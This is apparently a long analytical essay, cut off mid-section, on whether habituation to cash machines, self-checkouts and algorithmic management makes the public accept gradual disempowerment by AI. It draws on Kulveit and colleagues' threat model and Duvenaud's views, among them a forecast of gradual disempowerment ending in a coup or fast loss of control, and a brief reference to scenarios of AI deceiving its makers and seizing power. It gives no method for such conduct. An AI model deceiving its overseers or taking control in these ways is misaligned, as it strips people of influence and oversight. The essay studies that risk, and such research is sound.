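# How gradual everyday automation shapes public acceptance of human disempowerment

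## The question, and what gradual disempowerment means

Over the past sixty years, businesses have moved many small tasks from people to machines. Banks installed cash machines, which did part of a teller's job. Supermarkets installed self-checkouts, where shoppers scan their own groceries. More recently, employers have adopted algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, monitors it, and sometimes rewards or disciplines workers. None of these small steps looked like a decision about who runs society.

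Some AI researchers now expect a much larger transfer, in which AI takes over most work and, with it, most of people's influence over the economy, culture and government. It is an open question whether decades of cash machines and self-checkouts would make people less likely to resist that. Someone who has scanned her own shopping for ten years may find an AI tax inspector unremarkable, or the error messages and closed tills may have convinced her that she doesn't want one.

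Researchers use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the best-known argument that this is a risk in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which they released in January 2025 and published that July at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

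### The argument

Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe imagined an AI system that deceives its makers and seizes power quickly. Kulveit and colleagues do without the deception and without the seizure. In their scenario things can go wrong even if every AI does what its operators ask. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
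2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought to function at all.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
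6. If they drift far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody ever staged a coup.

The most important part of the second claim is the dependence on people. Voting and shopping are explicit influence, because people do them to get a result. People also have implicit influence simply because somebody needs them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them fed and more or less willing, whether or not it holds elections. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an August 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He pointed out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers. He thinks Canada's pandemic lockdowns ended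 sooner than health officials wanted because the economy needed people back at work. A man who declares himself president on the radio still has to win over the soldiers, who might refuse, whereas a robot army would obey whoever held the administrator's password.

People exercise this kind of influence without noticing, just by turning up to work. So they might not notice losing it either.

Oil states are about the closest thing we have to a test, because their governments can fund themselves without relying on their citizens' labour. Duvenaud brought up Saudi Arabia and Norway. Saudi Arabia gives comfortable jobs to a favoured class and allows little political freedom. Norway was a strong democracy before the oil money came, and it committed itself to sharing the proceeds. So a government that needs its people less doesn't automatically mistreat them. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes,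 so Norway is only a mild version of the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. It is relative when people's share of wealth and influence falls while their living standards hold steady or rise. It is absolute when they can no longer secure what they need, in the extreme case food and housing. Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to come first and to feel rather nice. He expects goods and services to become cheap and people to enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them, until a basic resource such as land or energy runs short. He compares these people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

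This order of events matters a lot for public acceptance because people judge a change by comparing it with a baseline. Someone whose baseline is last year's standard of living would find little to complain about during the relative stage, even as she lost her say in how things are run.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind the gradual disempowerment scenario. Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or some other fast loss of control.

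### Why people might not stop it

People often tell Duvenaud that they wouldn't let things get that far. His main answer is competition. Once machines perform surgery more safely than humans, a hospital that puts a human in charge of an operation looks reckless, and so does a company or ministry that keeps humans in important roles. He thinks this would hold "even if everybody in the whole civilisation loves humans" and would rather keep them in charge.

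Seeing the problem coming may not help much. Duvenaud's examples are the First World War, which many people could see coming, and companies growing more bureaucratic, which everyone has watched many times. He makes a similar point about clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know what they're making, but a producer who stops loses the audience to one who doesn't.

He doesn't expect voters to be content, either. In his forecast, people fear for their jobs and politicians promise to protect them, but the politicians find no workable way to slow automation. Frustrated voters object at every election and look for someone who promises more, but they never get the protection they want.

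Kulveit and colleagues add that each social system puts pressure on the others. Economic power shapes what people read and what governments decide, and cultural change alters how people vote and what they buy. A public that wanted to use the state to restrain the economy might therefore find that economic power was already influencing the state. They also worry that societies lack "cultural antibodies", meaning learned defences against harmful ideas, for a culture that AI increasingly produces.

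Affection for machines could matter too. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users were intensely attached to it that the company gave in to their protests. Duvenaud takes this as an early sign that people will lobby for resources to go to AIs. He concedes that it isn't itself disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted.

Kulveit came closest to a theory of acceptance in a later essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least inevitable. He argues that it appeals to people because the alternatives are painful to think about. People grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history, and an ideology that presents defeat as progress helps with all three. This is close to what psychologists call rationalization, in which people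 come to think better of a situation because they are, or soon will be, stuck with it.

Kulveit does touch on ordinary technology when he says that a few centuries of rising prosperity have taught people to assume that technical progress is good. That very broad lesson comes from experience with machines, but he thinks it clashes with fears about AI rather than settling them. He also thinks the discomfort is strongest among people close to AI development, a group that excludes most people who use everyday automation such as self-checkouts.

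This argument could hold even if the public hated every step, so habituation to everyday machines is not its main mechanism. Acceptance might, however, remove public resistance that would otherwise slow the process. Duvenaud grants that such resistance could work. AI would strengthen competitive pressures, but good AI advice would also help people see what was happening and coordinate against it, and he finds it unclear which effect would win. Whether the public had got used to machines such as cash machines would matter if the two effects were closely matched, but not if competition would win regardless.

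### What the shopper at the till has agreed to

Suppose a woman walks into a supermarket at nine in the evening. The staffed tills are closed, so she scans her groceries at a machine, pays and goes home.

The shop's records show only that a shopper used the self-checkout machine. She may think the arrangement is perfectly all right, in which case she accepts it. Or she may dislike it but say nothing because she can't imagine that a complaint would reopen the staffed till, in which case she is resigned to it. Inability to refuse is separate from both, because it describes her situation rather than her attitude. If there was no cashier and she needed the food, she was unable to refuse the machine, whether she was delighted or furious about using it.

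People often confuse use with approval, mostly because use is much easier to count. *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* (Broderick, 2026) reports that more than half of transactions go through self-checkout where shops offer it, but that doesn't mean more than half of shoppers approve of it. Heavy use also seems to coexist with political objection. In 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to require a minimum ratio of staff to self-checkouts, under a law that takes effect in 2027 (Moran, 2026, *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout*).

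People may not be able to tell whether they chose to use AI or felt they had to. In the interviews behind *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters first described their use of generative AI as a personal choice to work more efficiently. As they kept talking, many of them turned out to be reacting to a profession in which AI seemed to be everywhere and declining it didn't seem possible. One recruiter thought they probably used it without realising.

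Most research on resignation is about privacy. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. The same attitude appears in online discussions of medical AI. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) describes people who see the spread of medical AI as inevitable and believe that powerful institutions will decide the matter without them.

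A resigned public and an accepting one look much the same because both are quiet, but they would probably behave differently if circumstances changed. Resigned people, unlike accepting ones, already dislike the automation but see no reason to think opposing it would work. If they were offered a vote they could win, or service from a person alongside the machine, they may well take it.

*From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), a study of mobile privacy, describes an in-between case. It uses the term "surveillance realism" for unease that coexists with normalization, the process by which something new comes to seem ordinary and people stop questioning it. The two coexist when people find alternatives hard to imagine. A survey that offered only "approve" and "disapprove" would not capture such a person's view well.

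### The hypothesis in five links

The idea that everyday automation prepares people for disempowerment is really a chain of separate claims:

1. People use a machine that has taken over a task or decision from a person.
2. Using it lowers their objection to that machine.
3. The lower objection spills over to other machines and to AI in general.
4. Because people object less, they organize less resistance.
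5. Because there is less resistance, human influence shrinks further than it otherwise would have.

The first of these is close to certain for cash machines and self-checkouts, but the other four are not. Suppose each of those four has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The whole chain then has about a 24% chance of holding. These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show how a story can be plausible at every step and still probably be false.

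Even the first link in the chain, use, would fail if shoppers queued for a cashier while machines stood free, or abandoned the machines as soon as staffed tills reopened. The word "use" also fits algorithmic management badly, because a warehouse worker's employer, not the worker, uses the software that sets her targets. For workers like her, the chain has to begin with being managed by software.

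The central claim is that using a machine lowers people's objection to it. Some theory supports this, including work on domestication, the process by which users fit a technology into their routines and values and are changed by it in turn. The claim would be weakened if people objected as much as before, or more, after using a machine for a while. Testing this requires following the same people over time, because those who hate a machine tend to avoid it. A comparison of users with non-users would therefore make use seem to lower objection even if it had not changed anyone's mind.

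Some evidence already counts against the hypothesis. In an experiment on railway ticketing and travel information, Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach's *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* (2008) found that forcing people to use a machine led to worse attitudes toward both the machine and the railway company. Offering an employee as a fallback offset this effect, which suggests that the lack of choice caused much of it. The mobile users in *From Neglect to Resignation* moved from practical acceptance to vigilance, and then to resignation when they felt they had too little control. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a survey, reports that acceptance of AI fell after chatbots became widespread. This is weaker evidence because the population-wide fall could be due to people who never used a chatbot.

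We would have reason to doubt that acceptance of one machine spills over to others if people who had warmed to self-checkout stayed just as opposed to an AI that decides on loans or prison sentences. They might reasonably think the two have little in common. Irritation with self-checkout could also spill over, making people more hostile to AI in general and more likely to resist it.

Organized resistance can continue even when fewer people object, because a few people who care a lot can organize while the majority is indifferent. The claim would be much weaker if resistance turned out to depend mainly on unions, money or free time, and hardly at all on how many people objected. Duvenaud's own forecast is hard to reconcile with it. He expects many people who lose their jobs to AI to become something like full-time activists, because they will have so much free time and depend so heavily on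 government support. Displacement, the replacement of people by machines, would then increase resistance. But he also expects governments to suppress that resistance, and he thinks protest will become less effective as people lose their economic role. For example, the Canadian truckers who blockaded Ottawa in 2022 could do so because they had trucks.

The remaining step, from weak resistance to lost influence, could fail in two ways. People might lose influence just as fast where they resisted fiercely, in which case competition would be the cause and acceptance would not matter. Or they might resist very little and still keep their influence, because they could take back what they had handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for the second possibility. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, and the paper's definition of permanent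 disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they never again have a realistic way to restore it. A town that lets software time its traffic lights has given up very little influence if the council can switch the software off next week.

Much the same holds for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts deferring to an AI as disempowering only when it leaves someone with, for instance, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. The study connects this to the larger scenario, in which people become less central to the systems around them and have fewer ways to act on those systems, and so to express their values through them.

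Testing this last step would require a way to measure lost influence, and nobody has a good one yet. According to Wiblin's summary of the Duvenaud interview, Deger Turan, another of Kulveit's co-authors, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud calls the problem very hard because they would have to define what it means for a group to want something, then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

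## Theory: how machines become part of ordinary life

If using a machine makes people object to it less, repeated use must change them in some way. Two social theories describe what that change might be. Domestication theory describes how people fit a strange new device into their lives. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, used the term "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, to describe how devices change people's lives a great deal while hardly anyone pays attention. Neither theory predicts that people will come to accept technology, although Winner gives a reason to think their acceptance may not be necessary.

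### Taming a device

Domestication theory grew out of research on television. Until the late 1980s, media scholars mostly analysed programmes as texts, and few studied what viewers did at home. Then video recorders, games and home computers began to compete for the same screen, and a group around Roger Silverstone at Brunel University began studying these devices together. Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out the theory in a 1992 chapter of Silverstone and Hirsch's *Consuming Technologies*. They took the name from the taming of wild animals, as their colleague Haddon (2007) recalls in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*.

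The chapter treats the household as a "moral economy", a phrase from the historian E. P. Thompson. A household trades with the commercial world, but it runs on its own values, routines and sense of who its members are. A television in a shop is one of thousands of identical sets for sale, but once a family brings it home, somebody has to decide whether it belongs in the bedroom, whether it stays on during dinner and who holds the remote control. Families can settle these questions differently, so the same set can have quite different uses and meanings in different homes.

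Four processes turn a commodity into a possession, and AURA Lab's *Domestication (Domestication Theory)*, a teaching summary, illustrates them with a smart speaker. Appropriation covers bringing the speaker into the home, including any argument about whether to buy it. Objectification means giving it a place, such as the kitchen counter, where visitors can see it. Incorporation makes it part of the daily routine, with news in the morning, timers for cooking and music at dinner. Conversion happens when the family tells friends that they couldn't live without the speaker, and it becomes part of how they present themselves to others.

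By this point the speaker is ordinary, which looks a lot like normalization. But any of the four could have gone differently. Someone might refuse to have a microphone in the kitchen, or the family might tell their friends that they regret buying the speaker. The early researchers expected such resistance. According to Haddon, they studied how household members negotiated and quarrelled over rules, and why people reject technologies as well as why they choose them. One of their later projects looked at middle-class households that had turned down cable television alongside those that had taken it.

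A device that has become part of someone's routine can also stop fitting into it. Haddon and Silverstone studied how changes in circumstances affected how people working from home, single parents and people entering retirement related to the technology they owned. Someone who enjoyed having a telephone, for example, may come to dread it once their employer starts calling them at home.

In 1996 Silverstone and Haddon extended the theory to design. Designers build a product around an imagined user, and real households then rework what it is for. What those households do can shape the next version. People who can influence products this way have kept some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

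Other researchers applied the theory beyond the home. A group in Trondheim, Norway, argued early on that it should cover everyday life in general, and one of them, Knut Sørensen, wrote about how Norway as a whole domesticated the car. A family can decide who drives, but it can't build the roads or set the speed limits. Pierson applied the idea to small businesses, where a new technology may or may not fit into existing work. These wider versions matter more here than the original because gradual disempowerment would happen to economies and states, which families have little control over.

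### Self-checkout in Trondheim

Sørensen replaced the four household processes with three dimensions that suit any setting: what people do with a technology, what it means to them, and what they have to learn. Stovner (2022) used these dimensions to study self-checkout in a Norwegian master's thesis, *Automation in grocery stores*. She worked mainly in two Trondheim shops of the same chain, one that had added self-checkouts alongside its staffed tills in spring 2021 and one that had only self-checkouts. Between June and October 2021, she interviewed eight workers, including one from a third shop that had closed, watched the machines in seven sessions of an hour or two, and spoke with seventeen customers for about a minute each.

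She also considered people who avoided the machines, using Sally Wyatt's classification of people who don't use the internet. "Resisters" have never wanted the technology, "rejecters" tried it and gave it up by choice, the "excluded" have never had access, and the "expelled" had access and lost it.

Many customers chose a till for reasons unrelated to automation. Some took a full trolley to the cashier because the self-checkout had no room for it, and others took beer or tobacco there to avoid waiting for an age check. A student who usually scanned his own shopping went to the cashier when he had a lot of it, but his choice of till doesn't make him a supporter or an opponent of the machines.

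Other customers did have a position. Three, all over fifty, told Stovner they would never use a self-checkout. A man in his forties had tried it and gone back to the cashier because he liked the contact. Several refused because they didn't want to take the cashiers' jobs. One woman in her fifties predicted that "people will lose their jobs" and worried that machines would also replace the people at her doctor's office.

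This is spillover, but in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. The self-checkout gave her a reason to worry about a much more serious kind of automation. A single example shows that this reaction happens, but not how common it is.

Most workers in the mixed shop disliked working beside the machines, which they found dull, and missed talking to customers. Yet most of them used self-checkouts when they did their own shopping, so anyone counting users at the till would have recorded them as satisfied.

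Customers also changed what the shops did, and both sides in a sense renegotiated how the machines were used. From 2015 the shop that later closed offered 10% off to anyone who used its hand-held scanners, and it posted a worker by the machines to invite people over. The scanners never caught on, and after a year or two the shop switched to ordinary self-checkouts. Some shoppers in Norway weighed expensive nuts and paid for them as cabbage, a use that no designer had planned. The Trondheim shops responded to theft with more cameras, or with exit gates that open only for a receipt.

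Stovner stopped customers at the staffed tills and asked why they had chosen them, so her sample leans heavily towards people who avoid the machines. Their answers are good evidence of the reasons people have, but they provide no evidence of how common each reason is.

### Generative AI in Croatia

Researchers have started to apply the same theory to chatbots. *Playful exploration*, a study of online communities, describes people taming a "wild" technology by getting ChatGPT to write job applications, decline party invitations and suggest dinner recipes.

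Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović (2026), in *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens*, surveyed 500 members of an online panel to gauge how far AI tools have become part of everyday life. They divided respondents into users, who used AI tools at least a few times a month, and non-users, who used them rarely or never. About 55% were users, but half of those who used the tools at all spent an hour a week or less on them.

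The 118 people who had never used AI could give more than one reason. Some 57% felt they didn't know enough about it, 33% had no interest, 27% distrusted it, and only 17% mentioned specific fears. Mravunac and colleagues conclude that domestication often breaks down at appropriation, before the tool enters the person's life. Most of these people were not avoiding AI in protest, so non-use is a poor measure of resistance, and no better a guide than use to someone's opinion of a technology.

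AI users had much warmer attitudes toward it than non-users. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that AI tools can help with daily tasks was 4.1, against 3.0 for non-users. But this compares the two groups at a single moment, so people who were already keen on AI may have been more likely to start using it. The statements they rated also covered only usefulness and familiarity, not whether AI should make decisions about people.

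About 30% of the non-users agreed that AI tools would be essential in their own lives within a few years. Some may look forward to this, while others may be resigned to it. The survey covered only appropriation and incorporation. It left out conversion, the process in which people tell others what a technology means to them. Conversion is the process closest to acceptance, so the study measures how far AI has entered daily routines much better than it measures how people feel about that.

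A larger Croatian survey suggests that AI use can spread without the public becoming more accepting of it. According to Hina's *AI use rises in Croatia, ChatGPT most popular tool*, a news agency report on a poll of 2,500 people, the share using AI rose from 24% to 47% in a year, and in the same poll Croatians for the first time saw more risk than opportunity in it. The new users may not be the people who became worried, but the public as a whole clearly didn't become more favourable as use spread.

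### Sleepwalking

Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, starts from the word "use". People usually divide their dealings with technology into making, which they leave to engineers, and using, which they consider simple because you pick up a tool, do something with it and put it down again. On this view, the only moral question is whether you used the tool well, as with a knife that can slice bread or stab a passer-by.

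Winner thinks this leaves out most of what matters, because technologies also structure what people do. He imagines two neighbours on the same street, one walking and one driving. The driver wants to invite his friend to dinner. He honks, which startles the friend, then shouts over the traffic until the car behind honks at him and he has to drive on without an answer. Driving has made an ordinary kindness difficult, and a manual on how cars work wouldn't explain why. In a city built around driving, a person on foot starts to look suspicious. Winner mentions a man in San Diego whom the police repeatedly arrested for taking long walks at night.

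Winner uses television to show how far this can go without anybody intending it. Hardly anyone who bought an early set planned to use it to keep children occupied, but that became one of its most common uses. A person who turns the television off still lives among colleagues who talk about last night's programmes and children who grew up watching them, so Winner grants only in a trivial sense the common reply that you can always turn it off.

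In Winner's account, societies mostly make such large changes without agreeing to them. They ask whether a device meets a need, works better than the last one, makes a profit or saves trouble. They discover its other effects later and call them side effects. Winner compares this to signing a series of social contracts and learning the terms afterwards.

Winner thinks people get one good chance to notice a new pattern, which is when they first meet it. A student once told him that an essay would be late because it had "crashed". Winner assumed the argument had collapsed, but the student meant the computer. He realised that he was being asked to accept a new kind of excuse and new rules about blame. Before long he was used to computers crashing, and it was happening to his own papers too. If he is right, people pay most attention to a change when it is new, which is also when they know least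 about where it leads.

Winner rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology drives society and people can only watch, because he thinks it ignores real choices. He is puzzled that people so willingly fail to make those choices. Some communities do make them. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism* gives the example of the Amish, who put a single telephone in the middle of the community for emergencies but were among the quickest to adopt solar power, because it suited their values.

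Sleepwalking differs from acceptance because Winner's sleepwalkers haven't judged the change at all. Resistance can therefore be weak even when nobody has become less opposed to the change. People might have objected strongly if someone had asked them about the whole change, but they only met it one convenient step at a time. If this is how it works, the weak resistance might be fairly easy to reverse, since people would still object once they considered the whole change. A public that had thought about disempowerment and come to like it would be much harder to persuade.

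Winner argues from examples and doesn't explain how to tell someone who is sleepwalking from someone who has thought about television and enjoys it. The customers at Stovner don't seem to be sleepwalking. One of them moved from talking about the grocery till to talking about the doctor's office in about a minute. Winner could reply that the mixed shop had installed its machines only months earlier, when people would still notice them, but Norway's first fully self-service grocery shop had opened ten years before that. Interviewing the same customers again in 2031 would help show whether they still notice the machines.

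### When nobody can refuse

AURA Lab reports a common criticism of domestication theory, that it underplays power and money and treats negotiation as freer than it is. A family can put a smart speaker in a drawer, but customers in Stovner's fully automated shop had no cashier to go to, and older people there used the machines whatever they thought of them.

Some shoppers left instead. The manager of the mixed shop said that customers came to him because other shops had given up their staffed tills. Leaving works only as long as another shop keeps staffed tills. Like Winner's off switch, it depends on what other people do, so a shopper who chooses the cashier today can't ensure that there will be one next year.

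If the last cashier goes, this shopper will fall outside Wyatt's classification, which covers people who don't use a technology, willingly or otherwise, but not people who use it and would rather not. These reluctant users matter most here. The Croatian survey has a similar gap, because Mravunac and colleagues deliberately left out technologies that people cannot meaningfully choose whether to use.

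Domestication theory gives no firm prediction about how people will feel about a machine they have to use. Psychologists have found two opposite responses to losing a choice, and the theory could describe either. One is reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom is being taken away, which might lead people to hate the machine. The other is rationalization, which might lead them to think the machine was a good idea all along.

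At work, people often have to live with someone else's decisions about how a machine fits into their day. Managers of the mixed shop in Trondheim required one worker to stand by the self-checkouts at all times. In the fully automated shop, workers could leave the checkouts to stock shelves, and these workers talked about having more freedom. The machines were much the same in both shops, and a management rule accounted for much of the difference.

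A warehouse worker managed by software has no part in acquiring or placing it, and she probably doesn't show it off to her friends. Of the four processes, that leaves only incorporation, which is reversed because she has to fit her day to the software's schedule. "Taming" is therefore a strange word for what she does, although she may still find some room to negotiate, for instance by learning which targets her supervisor actually checks.

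The same problem arises with an AI tax inspector, which citizens cannot opt out of. Domestication would have to happen at Sørensen's scale, through laws, courts and elections, as it did when countries set speed limits for cars. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, these institutions stop responding to people. The theory therefore fits the scenario's early years rather well, when people can still reject the machine, but fits the later years badly.

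### How much, and because of what

Haddon describes domestication research as mainly qualitative, which suits a theory about what things mean to people. Silverstone himself thought that quantitative data could usefully complement it. Without such data, we can't tell how large any effect is. Suppose self-checkout makes nine shoppers in ten slightly more relaxed about automation and makes the tenth furious. Good interviews would find both kinds of shopper, but they wouldn't show whether the public as a whole had become easier or harder to mobilize.

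Establishing cause is harder still. The man in his forties who went back to the cashier may have learned from using the machine that he valued human contact, or he may have valued it all along and tried the machine anyway. Following him for several years would show the order in which his views changed, but not what he would have thought if the shop had never installed the machine. To find that out, researchers would need to assign people at random to use a machine or not, then compare the two groups.

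## Experiments: how people adjust to change and to lost choices

Researchers have tested separate parts of how people adjust to gradual automation. Some have measured how quickly a change stops seeming unusual, and others have measured how people react when they lose a choice. A few of these studies involved ticket machines or AI. Most lasted minutes or weeks, and the only one that tracks years of exposure is about the weather, not automation. Nobody has run a long randomized experiment, such as assigning some people to live with cash machines for ten years, and nobody is likely to.

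### How quickly a baseline moves

Weather is useful for studying how people adjust to change because everyone experiences it and it changes at different speeds in different places. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied what people compare current temperatures with. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the tweets about weather in each county each week. If people tweeted about the weather more than usual, they presumably found it remarkable.

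Moore and colleagues then checked whether people commented less on the same temperature in places that had already had it for several years. If early March in a county turns 3°C colder than it was in the 1980s, people there tweet about the cold a good deal in the first year, but stop remarking on it after more than five such years in a row. By these estimates, people base their idea of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago. Hot, humid weeks became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

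People might have stopped commenting on the weather because they no longer minded it. To find out, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of all the tweets that didn't mention weather. Extreme cold and humid heat both made people gloomier, and the effect was just as strong after five to ten years of exposure.

This is the clearest measurement we have of a moving baseline, but it doesn't measure acceptance. Anyone who counted only the weather tweets would have wrongly concluded that people had accepted the cold. The result fits Winner's idea that people notice a new pattern mainly when they first encounter it, and it suggests that if shoppers don't talk about self-checkouts, we can't infer much about whether they like them.

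Moore and colleagues' study isn't an experiment, because they didn't control the weather. But people didn't choose their cold spells, so the study avoids the main problem with comparing users and non-users of a machine, who often chose whether to use it. The bigger difficulty is that nobody is to blame for the weather. People might keep talking about a change for longer when they can blame someone for it, such as a supermarket manager.

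The paper projects temperatures in the United States to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The country gets much hotter relative to the climate of 1981 to 2010, but a typical year is only slightly warm relative to a baseline that shifts with people's expectations, and about a quarter of years seem cooler than expected.

### A toy model of small losses

The same arithmetic applies to any slow loss, including loss of influence. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

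A person starts with 100 points of influence over the institutions around her and loses *s* points each period. She doesn't feel the total loss. She feels the gap between what she has and her baseline, and each period the baseline moves far enough to close a share *a* of the previous period's gap. So

gap(t) = (1 − a) × gap(t − 1) + s

If this goes on long enough, the gap settles at s/a, where the baseline catches up by as much as she loses. She protests if the gap reaches 20.

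| Period | Total lost at 5 a period | Gap if a = 0.5 | Gap if a = 0.2 | Gap after a single loss of 100, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 35 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 40 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 10.0 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

If she adjusts quickly, with a = 0.5, the gap never gets past 10, and she loses everything by period 20 without protesting. If she adjusts more slowly, with a = 0.2, the gap rises towards 25, and she protests in period 8, after losing 40 points. If she loses all 100 points in one step, she protests at once.

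In this model, protest limits how fast influence can shrink but not how far. Any loss smaller than 20 × a per period can continue until no influence is left. After a sudden loss with a = 0.5, she is angry enough to protest for only three periods before she is used to having no influence, so opponents of a sudden change would have to win quickly.

The weather study gives a very rough estimate of *a*. If the weather in people's baseline is about four years old on average, a steady trend keeps them about four years' worth of change behind, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.25 per year. With losses of 5 a year, the gap would approach 20 but never reach it. That puts her right at the threshold between protest and silence, which mostly shows how much the result depends on where this invented threshold is set.

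Several of the model's assumptions could easily fail. For example, it assumes a person with no long-term memory, but real people can learn about the past from parents, photographs and statistics. A union with a record of how many cashiers a chain employed in 2010 could quickly restore the old baseline.

She also compares her situation only with her own past, while people compare theirs with their neighbours' too. Someone whose bank has closed its counter may stay annoyed for as long as the next town still has one. Her baseline would then not move until that town lost its counter as well.

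Sudden events would also break the pattern. Moore and colleagues studied average temperatures and think storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to. In the model, a quick adjuster who has settled at a gap of 10 will protest if she loses an extra 10 points in one bad period. A serious failure of an automated benefits system might cause a loss like that for many people at once.

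The assumption that people protest about the gap may be the least safe one. In the tweets, people commented less over time, but their mood stayed bad. Slow losses are dangerous if people protest because something surprises them, but if they protest because they have been unhappy for years, small losses will add up and eventually provoke them anyway.

Finally, people adjust at different speeds. A public in which nine in ten people adjust quickly and one in ten slowly would still contain many protesters by period 8.

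### When the common starts to look right

Some psychologists suspect that failing to notice a machine leads people to think it is all right, because they don't clearly separate what is common from what is good. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 habits and events, such as watching television. Some guessed the average amount, some gave the ideal amount, and some said what amount was normal. For television, their mean answers were 4 hours a day for the average, 2.3 for the ideal, and 3 for the normal amount. They put the average number of lies at 24 a week and the normal number at 8. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal.

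Bear and Knobe then showed that people learn what is normal in this mixed way. They invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and showed 302 people a hundred of them, for one second each, with a grade for how well each worked. When people adjusted a picture to make a normal stagnar, the length they chose depended on both how long most stagnars had been and which lengths had earned good grades.

For everyday automation to win acceptance, though, the influence has to run the other way, so that people judge something good because it is common. Bear and Knobe say they didn't test this, but they cite suggestive work with children. Children who heard that a group always eats orange berries inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. In a newspaper essay, *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe go further, arguing that most of the time people don't stop to distinguish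 what is typical from what is acceptable.

Their own data include a counterexample, which suggests that people can call something normal while wishing it hardly ever happened. Participants guessed that about 28% of middle school students are bullied, said the ideal figure would be about 2%, and put the normal figure at 27%.

Evidence from adults is more direct. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* describes an experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which people found torture more justifiable and more effective when they read that it was a long-standing practice. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, surveyed 5,053 people about real drugs and about hypothetical drugs with the same properties. Support for legality was about 39 points higher for the median legal drug than for its hypothetical counterpart, and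 about 13 points lower for the median illegal drug than for its counterpart.

If this carries over to machines, people might defend an AI tax inspector that already exists and reject an identical one as a proposal. But Hamrak and Simonovits also found that telling randomly chosen people how harmful the drugs were partly corrected the bias in favour of legal ones, reducing it by about 18 points. And most legal drugs have been around for people's whole lives, which few automated services have.

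Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested something similar with AI. They asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm where either the boss or the other staff usually consulted one of two sources, an AI tool or a senior analyst. Participants then read which source they themselves had used, and that the client was unhappy with the resulting report. They rated their regret on a five-point scale.

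People who had used AI reported more regret than people who had asked the analyst, by about 1.1 points when asking the analyst was the norm and about 0.6 points when using AI was the norm. Making AI the norm removed a little under half of the extra regret. Whether the boss or colleagues had set the example made no clear difference. An earlier study by Bogard and Shu found that a norm in favour of algorithms could completely reverse the aversion to them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

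Some of the remaining regret seems to arise because it is harder to blame ChatGPT for bad advice than to blame a senior analyst. That would still be true if everyone in the office used ChatGPT. The experiment also tests acceptance only indirectly, because regretting a bad market report is very different from objecting to AI running a tax office.

### Stuck with it, or fighting it

People can change their minds about a policy within days, whereas getting used to the weather takes years. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reports three field studies of what happens when something people expect becomes real. The Association for Psychological Science describes the studies in more detail in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

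In San Francisco, she used Facebook ads to recruit people for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. The ban was more popular among people who answered on the Tuesday after it began than among those who answered on the Tuesday before. This is the weakest of the three studies because it compares different people, and opinion could have shifted that week for some other reason.

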